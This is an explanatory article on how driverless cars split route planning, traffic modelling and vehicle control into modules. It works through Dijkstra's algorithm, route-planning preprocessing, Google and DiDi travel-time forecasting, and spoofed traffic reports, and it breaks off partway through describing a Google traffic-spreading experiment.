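# How driverless cars divide route planning, traffic learning and vehicle control, and what the division means for oversight and adaptation

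## What must a driverless car decide, and how is the work divided?

A driverless car is a road vehicle that an automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, can drive without a human driver. The ADS may work almost anywhere a person could drive, or only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for.

Most developers build the ADS out of modules. Each module has its own task, inputs and outputs, and a team can test and replace it separately. An interface is the agreed form of what one module passes to another. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) still call modular design predominant, although some makers now train one large neural network to perform most of these tasks (an end-to-end system).

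### One trip, three time scales

A passenger orders a driverless car from a railway station to a hospital across the city. Before the car sets off, it needs a route, perhaps by the ring road or over the bridge. That choice holds for many minutes and changes only if, say, the bridge closes. Halfway down the first street, a bus pulls in at a stop, and the car has a few seconds to decide whether to wait behind it or go round. While going round, the car corrects its steering and speed many times a second.

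In 1985, the psychologist John Michon divided human driving into three levels in much the same way. At the strategic level, the driver decides whether to go, when, and by which roads. The tactical level covers manoeuvring in traffic, such as overtaking, changing lanes and choosing a speed. The operational level covers steering, braking and accelerating, the small corrections that a practised driver makes without thinking. Clinicians use the same scheme to assess whether patients can drive again after a brain injury, and *Real-life study of the accuracy of tools for assessing fitness to drive* gives rough times of minutes or even hours for strategic decisions, seconds for tactical ones and milliseconds for operational ones. Drivers work at all three levels at once. Salvucci (2006), in *Modeling Driver Behavior*, describes driving as a changing set of basic tasks that the driver has to interleave.

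Michon was writing about human drivers, but the car industry applied the same levels to machines. The main reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering association's standard usually called J3016. Its central term is the dynamic driving task, which covers all the real-time operational and tactical functions needed to operate a vehicle in traffic. These include steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn. The task excludes strategic functions, such as scheduling the trip and selecting destinations and waypoints.

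SAE International leaves a trip's timing, route and destination out of the dynamic driving task because the user decides them, even when navigation software helps. It allows that a taxi or delivery fleet may automate the timing, the route and sometimes the destination for whoever dispatches the cars. An automated driving system (ADS), by definition, performs the whole dynamic driving task on a sustained basis, so a car could have a complete ADS and still depend on a person to pick every street.

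J3016 is voluntary and imposes no requirements, but SAE International wrote it partly to help lawmakers settle the scope of their rules, and other documents now use the same division. FAME's *Dynamic driving task* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, repeats J3016's definition almost word for word. *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Connected Automated Driving's summary of the draft UN regulation of January 2026, describes an active ADS as performing "the full tactical and operational functions" of the vehicle. Rules written in these terms cover how the car passes the bus much more than why the route led down that street. The ADS still has to cope with a bad route. If the chosen road has flooded, detecting the water and responding to it is part of the dynamic driving task.

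### The usual modules

The easiest way to see why each module exists is to start at the wheels and work back, as *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021) does for a self-driving car that its authors developed. The module that works the steering and brakes needs a path to follow. The module that plans the path needs to have the car's own position and some account of where everything else is about to be. That account depends on a list of what is there now, which comes from the sensors. Run forwards, and with the route added, the chain looks like this in most designs:

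| Module | Takes in | Passes on | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Satellite positioning, motion sensors, lidar (laser ranging), map | The car's position and heading | Position updates up to 100 per second |
| Perception | Camera images, lidar and radar data | Objects with their positions and sizes; the state of traffic lights | 10–20 per second |
| Prediction | Perceived objects, the car's position | Likely paths of other road users over the next few seconds | 10 per second |
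| Route planner | Start, destination, road map | A series of roads or lanes | On request |
| Behaviour and motion planning | Route, predictions, traffic lights, the car's own state | A manoeuvre, then a trajectory | 10 per second |
| Vehicle controller | Trajectory, the car's own state | Steering, throttle and brake commands | 10–100 per second |

A trajectory is the car's planned positions and speeds over the next few seconds. Many systems also have an HD map, a detailed map of lanes, signs and signals. In Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, other modules query the map when they need it.

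The rates vary from car to car. *Enabling Level-4 Autonomous Driving on a Single $1k Off-the-Shelf Card* (2021) describes a design in which the cameras deliver 30 images a second and the lidars 10 scans. Tracking, prediction and planning each run 10 times a second, and the vehicle receives 100 commands a second. Motional, a developer of driverless cars, ran perception 20 times a second and prediction and planning 10 times a second, according to *Lab2Car* (2024). The car in *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture* issues only 10 commands a second, but its image recognition typically has to run several times faster because the tracking module needs a sequence of detections before it can follow an object.

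In *Enabling Level-4 Autonomous Driving*, perception and localisation reduce 100 megabytes of raw sensor data a second to 5 megabytes of description. The planner works only from this description, so it cannot use anything that perception leaves out.

Route planning, unlike the other tasks, does not run at regular intervals. In *A Survey on Hybrid Motion Planning Methods for Automated Driving Systems* (2024), the route planner runs only when the car can no longer follow its present route, for example because of a traffic jam or roadworks. Apollo's planning module can request a new route in such a case. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part II* (2023) divides the remaining work into behaviour planning and trajectory planning. Behaviour planning picks a type of action for the next several seconds (follow, yield, overtake, pass to the side), and trajectory planning turns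 that choice into a short path. For the car behind the bus, "pass to the side" is the behaviour, and the curve round the bus, with a speed at each point, is the trajectory.

Modules usually exchange this information by publishing messages and subscribing to them. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the perception module publishes a box around each detected object under an agreed topic, and the planning module subscribes to that topic. Neither module needs to refer to the other's inner workings, so engineers can replace one, even while the system is running.

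### Boss and its three planners

Boss, the car that won the 2007 Urban Challenge, is a clear early example of planning in layers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had called for vehicles that could drive 97 km through an urban environment, among other moving vehicles, while obeying the California Driver Handbook. Eighty-nine teams registered interest and eleven reached the final. Boss was a converted Chevrolet Tahoe that could drive itself in traffic at up to 48 km/h.

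*Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes a mission planner, a behavioural layer and a motion planner. The mission planner held the road network as a graph and computed the best route to the next checkpoint from every point on it, taking into account speed limits, blocked roads and the time that manoeuvres take. It could choose a slower road over a faster one that required a U-turn. If the car missed a turn, the planner already had the best route from the street it was on.

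The behavioural layer carried out that plan. It chose the lane, worked out whose turn it was at a junction, and set the motion planner a goal, normally a spot further along a lane. The motion planner then generated candidate trajectories towards the goal and scored them on nearness to obstacles, smoothness and distance from the middle of the lane. The best one went to the vehicle controller.

Information went up the stack as well. If a vehicle blocked Boss's way out of a junction, the behavioural layer waited 15 seconds and then marked that way through as expensive, and the mission planner looked for another. The mission planner needed no description of the stalled vehicle. A higher cost was enough. Blocked roads worked similarly, except that the added cost faded with time:

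c = p × 2^(−a/h)

Here p is the starting penalty, a is the time since Boss last observed the blockage, and h is a half-life. If the half-life were ten minutes, a closed street would carry an eighth of its penalty after half an hour, and Boss would be more likely to choose a route through it again. This is how Boss found out whether a road had reopened. Urmson and colleagues concede that a car can waste time on repeated visits to a blockage that nobody clears.

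### Where to cut

Boss shows that dividing the work among planners can succeed, but not why the work should be divided in that particular way. Parnas (1972) addressed this question for software in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. He argued that designers should list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and build each module to hide one of them from the other modules.

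Parnas's example was a small indexing program that reads lines of text, rotates the words in each line and sorts the results. Most programmers would write one module each for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. All of those modules then depend on how the program stores the text in memory, so a change in storage means rewriting every one. Parnas instead put storage in its own module, which other modules could reach only through a few simple functions, so the same change affected only that module. Parnas therefore warned that it is almost always a mistake to start from a flowchart of the processing when dividing a program into modules.

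The criterion gives sensible results for a car's handling of roads, traffic and tyres. When a city makes a street one-way, only the map should have to change. Traffic changes by the minute, so a separate traffic model can turn reports from many vehicles into a travel time for each road. The route planner can use that time whether the data came from phones or road sensors. Tyres wear, and some owners change them every winter. If only the vehicle controller deals with grip, the other modules can keep specifying positions and speeds as before.

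Real cars follow this only in part. Boss's motion planner contained a model of the car's tightest turn, strongest braking and delay in responding to commands, so that it would choose only trajectories the car could drive. Worse tyres would have made that model wrong too. The mission planner needed a figure for how long a U-turn takes, which depends on how the layers below it drive. No single module can therefore fully isolate the others from a change in grip.

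The usual list of modules (sense, perceive, predict, plan, control) looks much like the flowchart Parnas warned against. The division works well where a module hides something changeable, as the map does, but less well between prediction and planning. What the next driver will do depends partly on what the driverless car does, so neither module can finish its work before the other. Ullrich and colleagues accept the main benefit of fixed interfaces, which is that a team can update one module and check its safety without rechecking the whole system, as long as the module meets its specification. But they expect this benefit to run out as modules increasingly depend on each other in both directions, because circular reasoning between modules can then produce bad driving even when every message is permissible.

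### Four kinds of separation

"Separate" can mean at least four things here, and a car may have one without the others.

Two modules are separate in code if each is its own program behind an interface. In Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, users can replace a module such as localisation with their own software if they wrap it to fit the interface, according to the *Architecture 1.0* documentation.

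A developer can write perception and planning as separate programs but still train them together, so that each adjusts to the other's quirks. A new perception network may then require a new planner, even if the interface between them hasn't changed. Autoware's plans for learned driving start more cautiously, with a learned planner that can be trained on its own. It receives the car's position, boxes around nearby objects and the state of the traffic lights from the existing modules.

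Maintenance can be divided in yet another way. For Parnas, a module was "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", and two systems could be identical when running but differ in how people had divided the work. Boss's team came from Carnegie Mellon University, General Motors, Caterpillar, Continental and Intel. Its researchers could build and test their own parts fairly independently, but they had to judge the car by driving the whole of it, because a change that improved one component could make the car worse. They tested it against a playbook of more than 250 driving events. The boundaries between firms also need not match those between modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes carmakers such as Mercedes-Benz joining with suppliers such as NVIDIA for end-to-end driving technology, so two companies share the work on one car even where a single network does most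 of the driving.

Legal responsibility follows roles, and the roles in J3016 match the software only loosely. SAE International treats the driving system and the rest of the vehicle as separate actors, while acknowledging that they may share processors and code. It lists choosing a trip's route among the functions of whoever operates a driverless fleet, along with dispatching the cars and arranging remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives advice while the car keeps driving itself. Apollo has a separate module for routing, which is close to SAE International's division. Autoware plans both the route and the trajectory in one stack, which therefore covers parts of both roles. A taxi company that builds and dispatches its own cars has both roles anyway. In a privately owned car with the same software, the planning stack does the owner's part of the job when it chooses the bridge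 instead of the ring road, and the driving system's part when it pulls out around the bus.

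## How does the car choose a route?

A route planner treats the road network as a graph. Each junction is a vertex, and each stretch of road from one junction to the next is an edge with a weight, usually the expected driving time in seconds. A two-way street has an edge in each direction, and the two can have different weights. The planner looks for the route whose edges have the lowest total weight.

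### Dijkstra's algorithm on four junctions

Suppose a car has to get from A to D. It can go through B, where the two roads take 240 and 300 seconds, or through C, where they take 360 and 240 seconds. Adding the times shows that the route through B is quicker, at 540 seconds against 600. A route planner needs a method that also works with millions of junctions, and the standard one is an algorithm that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959.

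*Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, describes an algorithm for finding the fastest route. The algorithm records the best time found so far from the start to every junction, beginning with zero for the start and infinity for everywhere else. It then takes the junction with the lowest time among those it has not yet dealt with and checks every road leading out of that junction. If a road gives a neighbouring junction a better time than before, the algorithm records the new time and the road that produced it. It repeats these steps until the junction it takes is the destination.

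The search starts at A and records a time of 240 for B and 360 for C. B has the lower time, so the search continues from B and records 240 + 300 = 540 for D. It then continues from C, which would reach D at 600, so it keeps 540. Only D remains, and the recorded roads lead back from it through B to A. No other route can be faster because travel times are never negative. When the search picks a junction, every junction still waiting takes at least as long to reach from the start, so a detour through one of them could not arrive sooner.

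Now a queue forms between B and D, and the traffic model raises the time for that road from 300 seconds to 480. The search begins as before, but reaching D by way of B now takes 240 + 480 = 720 seconds. When the search gets to C, it finds a faster route to D that takes 600 seconds, so the route switches to C. The algorithm, the map and the other three travel times stayed the same.

### One number per road

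Even if the traffic model that produced the 480-second estimate were a large neural network trained on millions of journeys, the route planner would receive only a number of seconds for each road. This narrow interface is easy to inspect. An engineer who wants to know why the car went through C can look up the estimate, compare it with the time vehicles actually took from B to D, and run the search again with 300 seconds to check that the estimate caused the detour. The engineer can also work out how much an error would have mattered. The planner switches to the route through C when B–D takes more than 360 seconds, so the estimate could have been nearly two minutes too high without sending the car a slower way.

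A single travel time doesn't show why there is a queue or how certain the estimate is, so a road that reliably takes 480 seconds looks the same as one that might take 200 or 900. It also reflects current conditions, although the car may not reach B for several minutes. Bast and colleagues describe a wider interface that deals with this last problem by giving each road a function that relates its travel time to the time of day. Dijkstra's algorithm still works with these functions as long as setting off later never means arriving earlier.

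The company that runs the service decides how far outsiders can inspect the numbers. In *[Page update] Routing penalties*, a post on the forum of the navigation app Waze, a contributor reports confirmation that Waze measures its routing penalties in time, but says their exact values must stay undisclosed.

### Why large maps need preprocessing

Researchers usually test route planners on a road network of Western Europe with 18 million junctions and 42.5 million directed edges. Bast and colleagues found that Dijkstra's algorithm took 2.2 seconds to answer an average query on this network and examined 9.3 million junctions. Searching from both ends at once cut the time to 1.2 seconds. A passenger could wait that long, but a navigation service that received a thousand requests a second would need more than a thousand processor cores to keep up.

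Finding a route is much easier for a taxi fleet confined to one city. The Stuttgart region network used in *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues, 2025) has about 110,000 junctions. If search time grows roughly in proportion to network size, Dijkstra's algorithm without preprocessing would need around a hundredth of a second. Preprocessing therefore matters most for services that cover whole continents.

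The best-known form of preprocessing is contraction hierarchies. According to *Parallel Contraction Hierarchies Can Be Efficient and Scalable* (2024), many systems use it, including Google Maps. It works because long journeys tend to share the same few major roads. The preprocessing ranks junctions by importance and removes them one at a time, starting with the least important. If the only shortest path between two of a junction's neighbours ran through it, the preprocessing adds a shortcut between them with the same total distance or travel time. A query then searches from both ends, following only roads and shortcuts that lead to more important junctions, until the two searches meet at a junction on the best route. In the tests by Bast and colleagues, an average query examined 280 junctions instead of 9.3 million.

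When costs change, the search can miss the fastest route because preprocessing discarded it as too slow at the old costs. If the four junctions are ranked B, C, A, D, from least to most important, removing B creates a shortcut from A to D that costs 540 seconds. Removing C creates no shortcut, because the route through C takes 600 seconds. When the queue forms, correcting the first shortcut to 720 seconds isn't enough. The search only moves up the ranking, so it never looks at C and returns the 720-second route even though the 600-second route is now faster.

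Repeating the preprocessing fixes this but takes minutes, and sometimes hours. *Customizable Route Planning* (Delling, Goldberg and colleagues, 2011) reports that raising the penalty for a U-turn from 1 second to 100 increased preprocessing time for one version of contraction hierarchies from 14 minutes to more than six and a half hours. With the higher penalty, driving round the block can become the quickest way to turn back, and junctions that hardly mattered before become important.

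Their own method avoids this by separating three things that change at different speeds. The first is the topology, which covers how roads connect and their fixed properties, such as length and speed limit. The second is the metric, which is how heavily each road and turn currently counts against a route. The third is the individual query.

The first stage uses only the topology. It divides the map into cells so that as few roads as possible cross between them, which can take an hour but needs repeating only when the road network itself changes. The second stage takes in the metric and works out, for each cell, the cheapest way from every entrance to every exit. A query then searches street by street only in the cells around the start and destination, and crosses the others by looking up the stored costs. (In practice the cells are nested, with small ones inside large ones.)

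Delling and colleagues could update the weight, such as travel time, of every road in Europe in about 5 seconds on an ordinary four-core workstation. Updating a single road took less than a millisecond because the change affected at most one cell at each level. Two years later, *Customizable Route Planning in Road Networks* (2013) reported that a complete update took a second or less and that Bing Maps was using the method.

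Bläsius and colleagues describe a later method, customizable contraction hierarchies, which applies the same separation to the ranked junctions. The preprocessing now adds shortcuts without regard to cost, and a separate step fills in the costs. In the example, A and D get a shortcut in any case. Filling it in means taking the smaller of 720 and 600, so the route through C survives. The survey gives these times for the European network:

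| Method | Preprocessing | Taking in new costs | One query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | None | None | 2,359 ms |
| Contraction hierarchies | 109 s | Repeat the preprocessing | 0.11 ms |
| Customizable route planning | 654 s | 1.05 s | 1.65 ms |
| Customizable contraction hierarchies | 367 s | 0.58–1.25 s | 0.14–0.30 ms |

The last row gives ranges because the planner can spend longer processing new traffic data in order to answer queries faster. With 1.25 seconds of processing, a query takes 0.14 milliseconds. The figures for the two middle methods come from earlier tests on a comparable machine, so small differences mean little. The survey's main finding is that a planner can take in fresh traffic data for a continent about once a second and still answer in well under a millisecond. The traffic model and the route planner therefore don't need to be merged for speed.

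### Lanes and turns

A navigation app can tell a driver to turn left at the next lights and let the driver choose the lane. A driverless car has to get into a lane that allows the turn, so its route-planning graph represents individual lanes. Each vertex is a section of lane, and the edges represent continuing to the next section or changing lanes.

Lanelet2, the open-source map library that Autoware uses, calls these pieces lanelets. Its routing guide, *lanelet2_routing*, from the open-source robotics project ROS, distinguishes a path from a route. A path is one ordered list of lanelets to the destination. A route contains every lanelet the car could use to get there without taking a different road. A car with only a path would need a new one before it could pull out around a stopped bus, but a route already includes the neighbouring lane.

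Autoware's *Mission Planner* documentation describes a message that represents the route as a series of road sections, each with one preferred lane and the neighbouring lanes that run in the same direction. The message identifies lanes by number and contains no geometry, because the developers did not want it to depend on how the map stores its data. This is consistent with Parnas's principle of information hiding, although the modules that send and receive the message still need matching maps to interpret the lane numbers.

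Turns need costs of their own, which belong to a pair of roads rather than to either one. *Turn Penalties at an Intersection* works through a crossing of two streets where cars drive on the right. Going straight on has no penalty, a right turn has one unit, and a left turn has two. Apollo treats some turns as costly too. *export/buildRoutingMap*, the documentation of a tool that reproduces Apollo's routing graph, takes its values from an Apollo configuration file and gives the cost of a lane as

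cost = length × √(15 km/h ÷ speed limit) + turn penalty

The penalty is 20 for a right turn, 50 for a left turn, 100 for a U-turn and normally 500 for a lane change. At a limit of 60 km/h, 100 metres of lane count for 50, so a lane change counts as much as a kilometre. A planner with these settings will take a fairly long detour to avoid changing lanes.

The documentation labels the turn penalties as equivalent to seconds, but the rest of the formula is a length in metres scaled by the speed limit, so the total is not a driving time. A road with four times the speed limit adds half as much to the total per metre, although the car would cover it in a quarter of the time. Somebody would have to convert a traffic model's 480 seconds before using them in this graph. The interface in the four-junction example was simple partly because both sides used the same unit.

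### Costs and prohibitions

The planner will choose a road or turn, no matter how high its cost, if every alternative is worse, but it never considers one that is prohibited.

Suppose the road from C to D is a steep track outside the car's operational design domain, and a developer discourages its use with a penalty of 1,000 seconds. The route through C now counts as 1,600 seconds, so on most days the car goes through B. Then a crash blocks B–D, the traffic model raises its estimate for that road to an hour, and the planner sends the car up the track. If the developer had forbidden the track, the car would have stayed in the queue, or refused the trip if B–D closed completely. Either would be better than taking a road the car cannot drive safely.

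Prohibitions can also do harm. Boss gave blocked roads a penalty that faded over time. If it had banned them instead, one stalled lorry could have cut off part of the course permanently.

In ROS's *lanelet2_routing*, cost modules influence which path the planner chooses, while a separate set of traffic rules, selected by country and type of road user, determines which lanes are passable. Changing a cost therefore can't open a forbidden lane. If no permitted path exists, the search returns no route.

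Other systems express a prohibition as a special number. Bläsius and colleagues give the wrong direction of a one-way street an infinite cost, so any route that includes it also has an infinite total cost. The crossing in *Turn Penalties at an Intersection* has one banned left turn, marked with a negative value. Software that mistook this value for an ordinary cost would treat the banned turn as the lowest-cost turn.

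The separation is useful because different people are responsible for the two kinds of setting. The traffic model supplies driving times, and the developer chooses penalties for turns and lane changes. A road authority decides which streets are one-way and where drivers may not cross a line, and the mapmaker records these rules. Apollo's graph has no edge for changing between two lanes separated by a solid line or a kerb. The traffic model can therefore update driving times every minute without changing which streets and lane changes are allowed.

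The developer also specifies the operational design domain, which *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes as a collection of statements about attributes such as infrastructure, weather and traffic. Before searching for a route, a planner can drop any road that fails one of these statements. Because some of them concern weather, the permitted network can shrink within hours. In November 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, suspended its whole Bay Area service during heavy rain and local flooding, as CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Regulators can also forbid roads. State regulators had barred Waymo's cars from California freeways the day before the suspension, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*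 (2026).

### Where to stop, and what to do when the road is blocked

A driverless car's destination has to include a place to stop, whereas a human driver can reach a hospital and then look for one. Autoware's mission planner rejects a destination if the car would stand at too great an angle to the lane or stick out beyond the lanes on the map. A bus stop could pass both of these geometric checks, so the map or the operator also has to supply the places where stopping is legal. Autoware.Auto, an older version of the software, started and ended its routes at parking spots marked on the map. As the car approaches, Autoware's other planning modules can still move the destination, for instance to avoid a parked vehicle, which may require a new route.

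Autoware's mission planner computes a route from a static map when it receives a destination, and keeps that route until it receives another destination. It doesn't account for other vehicles or roadworks, even roadworks that block a lane, so something else has to detect the blockage and request a change of route.

Autoware's *Planning* documentation lists one service that accepts a destination with waypoints and another that accepts a complete list of lane segments. Either can change the route while the car is moving. A fleet operator could therefore use traffic data to choose a route on its own server and send the car only the resulting lane segments. Tesla, by contrast, has merged routing into the neural network that drives the car.

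Autoware also requires a new route to leave the old one far enough ahead of the car, measured by how many seconds the car would take to get there at its current speed. If the threshold were ten seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h would need to be about 140 metres from that point. The developers ask for a generous distance because the safety check on a new route is less thorough than the checks on a trajectory. An emergency route to the side of the road takes priority over the normal one.

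Rerouting mostly helps cars that have not yet reached the obstruction. During the November storm, water from manholes flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. A routing penalty on Oak Street would have kept later cars away, but the stopped car needed a way past the water. Sometimes a car can get past an obstacle only by doing something its rules normally forbid.

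*Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (2023) proposes a planner that can help when a lane is blocked. The planner temporarily treats some forbidden areas as drivable, including bus lanes, parking spaces, gravel and the pavement, and it may plan across a solid line. It then searches this enlarged map and offers the resulting routes to a human operator. It finds several routes because the operator may reject the best-scoring one as too risky.

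## How do many vehicles' journeys become a picture of current traffic?

In the four-junction example, a queue formed between B and D, and the traffic model raised its estimated travel time for that road from 300 to 480 seconds. The model uses probe data, the positions and speeds that vehicles and phones report as they travel. A traffic service collects these reports, matches them to roads and calculates how long each road currently takes to drive. It then combines these times with data on past traffic, forecasts the next hour or so, and publishes travel times that a route planner can use.

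### From positions to travel times

A satellite position can be off by several metres, enough to place a car on the wrong one of two parallel roads. The service therefore matches a whole series of positions to the map. For example, if a car was on the motorway ten seconds ago and has not passed an exit, it is still on the motorway. Once the service has worked out which roads the car took, it can use the times the car entered and left each one to calculate how long it spent there.

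Averaging those times works badly when vehicles on the same road are doing different things. Cars waiting to turn left may queue while cars going straight on pass freely, so on busy roads approaching a junction Google Maps uses the speed for the particular turn, according to *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021). Carpool lanes cause the same problem. *How we created HOV-specific ETAs in Google Maps* (Ahmadian, 2025) gives the example of a Seattle motorway at rush hour, where cars in the carpool lanes averaged 65 mph and the rest averaged 25 mph, so an overall average would be wrong for both groups.

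Phone location data is too imprecise to show which lane a car is in. Google therefore uses the car's speed and estimated distance from the centre of the road to calculate the probability that each observation came from the carpool lane. It gives more weight to recent observations. Estimated arrival times became 75% more accurate for drivers who used the new carpool option.

### Live reports and history

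Suppose the road from B to D normally takes 300 seconds at this time of day, and six vehicles have just taken 540 seconds on average. A simple model could count the historical figure as if it were two more vehicles:

(2 × 300 + 6 × 540) ÷ 8 = 480 seconds

Counting history as two vehicles is a compromise. A single slow report would raise the estimate to 380 seconds, enough to send cars through C, even if the driver had only stopped to make a phone call. If history counted as eight vehicles, one slow report would raise the estimate to just 327 seconds, but the six genuine slow reports would raise it only to 403.

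The best balance between live and historical data also depends on how soon the car will reach the road. According to the documentation for Google's road-data service, it uses mostly live data for short routes and the nearby parts of long ones. It relies more on historical data for distant parts and for roads with few live reports.

Historical traffic patterns can go out of date quickly. Worldwide traffic fell by up to half when lockdowns began in early 2020, so Google began prioritizing patterns from the previous two to four weeks. The company also gets information about speed limits, tolls and restrictions from local governments, and reports of crashes and closures from drivers.

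### Forecasting in Google Maps

The model Derrow-Pinion and colleagues built for Google Maps is a graph neural network, in which connected points of a graph exchange information. Each point represents a road segment, typically 50 to 100 metres long. About 20 connected segments along a commonly used route form a "supersegment".

For each segment, the network receives live speeds from 17 consecutive two-minute windows. It also receives speeds for that time of the week, averaged over the past 17 weeks, for the periods just before and just after the forecast. The network passes information between neighbouring segments twice, then produces one travel time for the whole supersegment. The developers preferred this to adding up 20 separate predictions because their errors would add up too.

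Separate models forecast the travel time for a car entering the supersegment now, or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes. To estimate a long journey, the service works through the supersegments in order and uses the forecast for when the car should reach each one. In the four-junction example, the car reaches B after 240 seconds, or four minutes. If the forecast for B–D were 480 seconds for a car entering now and 380 seconds for one entering in ten minutes, interpolating between them would give this car an estimate of 440 seconds.

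The tests on New York data show what live data and history each contribute. The figures are root-mean-square errors in seconds for one supersegment, a measure in which large errors count for more than small ones:

| Method | Entering now | Entering in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Live speeds only | 42.3 | 69.6 |
| Historical speeds only | 48.0 | 51.8 |
| Neural network without road connections | 37.3 | 46.7 |
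| Graph neural network | 36.8 | 46.6 |

Live speeds predict current travel times better than historical speeds do, but historical speeds are better for predicting travel times an hour ahead. A neural network that learns from both is more accurate than either alone, even if it ignores how the road segments connect. Adding the connections reduced the error by less than a second per supersegment in all four cities tested, though the improvement was statistically significant and can add up over a long route.

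Once deployed, the new model cut the number of badly wrong arrival estimates by more than 40% in cities such as Sydney. Google's earlier models had applied linear regression to one segment at a time, so any neural network might have produced most of that gain.

Running the network for every request would have been too slow, so Google stored forecasts for about a million supersegments in a shared table and looked them up when a user asked for a route. The developers tested updates every 15 seconds and found no measurable loss of accuracy with intervals of up to two minutes. Route planners that take in new travel times in about a second can easily keep up.

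According to DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, another system first proposes some routes for Google Maps, the network estimates how long they will take, and the service ranks them by arrival time. Unlike the planner in the four-junction example, Google Maps therefore doesn't need a forecast for each road before the search begins. Engineers can still check the forecasts against real journeys, but tracing an error to one road is harder when a forecast covers 20 segments.

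### Models that update every hour

Later work has concentrated on unusual traffic. At DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, irregular congestion from causes such as accidents and holidays accounted for about 60% of major prediction failures in 2024, according to *DSETA* (Lyu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The paper's model handles short disruptions and lasting changes separately. Every hour it trains on the latest trips but keeps key parts of the network frozen, so that an afternoon of unusual traffic doesn't erase what it has learned about ordinary weekdays. Once a day it trains on several recent days to learn slower changes, such as new roads or changes of season.

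In live tests, the average error fell by 6.62% in Beijing, 2.40% in Xi'an and 0.73% in Wuhan. DiDi now uses the system for hundreds of millions of requests a day. A traffic model can therefore change every hour without any change to the software that drives the car.

*MixTTE* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes another DiDi system, in service since April 2025, which adds information about traffic on roads near the route. It also contains several small specialist networks, some of which came to handle mainly congested or unusual conditions. In a live test in one city, the average error fell from 116.7 seconds to 113.4. The share of estimates that were wrong by more than five minutes and more than 20% fell from 5.35% to 5.12%, or about one in twenty.

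### False reports

Now suppose there is no queue between B and D. Six drivers honestly report 300 seconds, and somebody adds three false reports of 540. With the same weight on history, the estimate becomes

(2 × 300 + 6 × 300 + 3 × 540) ÷ 11 ≈ 365 seconds

The planner switches routes at 360 seconds, so it sends cars through C. That journey takes 600 seconds, while the one through B would have taken 540, so each car loses a minute. The attacker needed only a third of the live reports to cause this delay.

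Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested this kind of attack on Waze. They used simulated vehicles, programs that send the service the same reports as a phone in a moving car. To avoid misleading real drivers, they chose empty roads in the small hours and stopped if another user came near. One slow simulated vehicle was enough to create a traffic jam on the map where there were no real users to contradict it, and Waze rerouted a test user around it. False reports of accidents and roadworks spread to Google Maps, but the false jams did not.

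Waze had some protection against false reports. Wang and colleagues inferred that it used a weighted average of speeds that favoured the larger group of vehicles. For the nine live reports above, their formula gives a travel time of 327 seconds rather than the plain average of 380, and the cars stay on the route through B. But if six reports were false and three honest, the formula would give 513 seconds, further from the truth than the plain average of 460. Favouring the majority works only while most of the vehicles are real, and an attacker who can simulate vehicles can produce a majority cheaply. Waze also let users mark a reported accident as "not there", but simulated vehicles could vote on this too.

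Wang and colleagues proposed a defence in which the service records when two phones are close together and builds a network from these records. Simulated vehicles cannot physically come near other phones, so they can connect to the rest of the network only through the few real phones that the attacker owns. They therefore form a cluster with suspiciously few links to everybody else. The researchers tested the defence in large simulations, and it limits the attacker's influence roughly in proportion to the number of real phones.

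In *Google Maps Hacks*, the artist Simon Weckert (2020) describes pulling 99 second-hand smartphones along a street in a handcart, which turned the street from green to red on Google Maps. The Next Web's *Artist fakes Google Maps traffic jam with 99 phones* places the demonstration in Berlin the previous summer. The phones correctly reported that they were on the street and moving slowly, but Google wrongly inferred that they were in slow cars. Records of which phones had been near each other would not have exposed the trick, because all 99 were really there.

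A driverless fleet can also check traffic reports with its cars' cameras and lidar. If the map shows a jam but the next car to pass finds an empty street, the operator has direct evidence against the reports. This helps only on roads the fleet still uses, and a false report of a jam tends to keep its cars away.

### When the forecast changes the traffic

Even truthful reports can lead to a bad result if too many cars respond to them in the same way. If every planner switches from B to C at 360 seconds, the queue may move to C, and the next update then sends every car back to B. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) calls this "overreaction" and notes that it has appeared both in mathematical models and on roads where many drivers use routing apps.

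Human drivers dampen the effect by ignoring advice. The same paper cites a study of vehicles with GPS units in which only about a third of users took the fastest available path. A driverless taxi takes the route it receives, so a large fleet with identical planners could overreact more strongly than the same number of human drivers, unless its operator spreads the cars across different routes.

Feedback also makes forecasts harder to judge. Suppose the model predicts 480 seconds for B–D, so half the cars go through C instead and B–D takes only 350 seconds. The forecast looks wrong by more than two minutes, although it might have been right if no cars had changed route.

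*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports a six-month experiment in which Google tried to spread traffic out in ten large US cities. The researchers chose roughly 100 congested road segments in each city and added a penalty for using them in the route search, so that Google Maps favored alternatives with similar travel times. They turned the penalty on and off for the whole city on alternating days, because comparing individual trips would have been misleading when drivers who kept their old routes also benefited from the lighter traffic.

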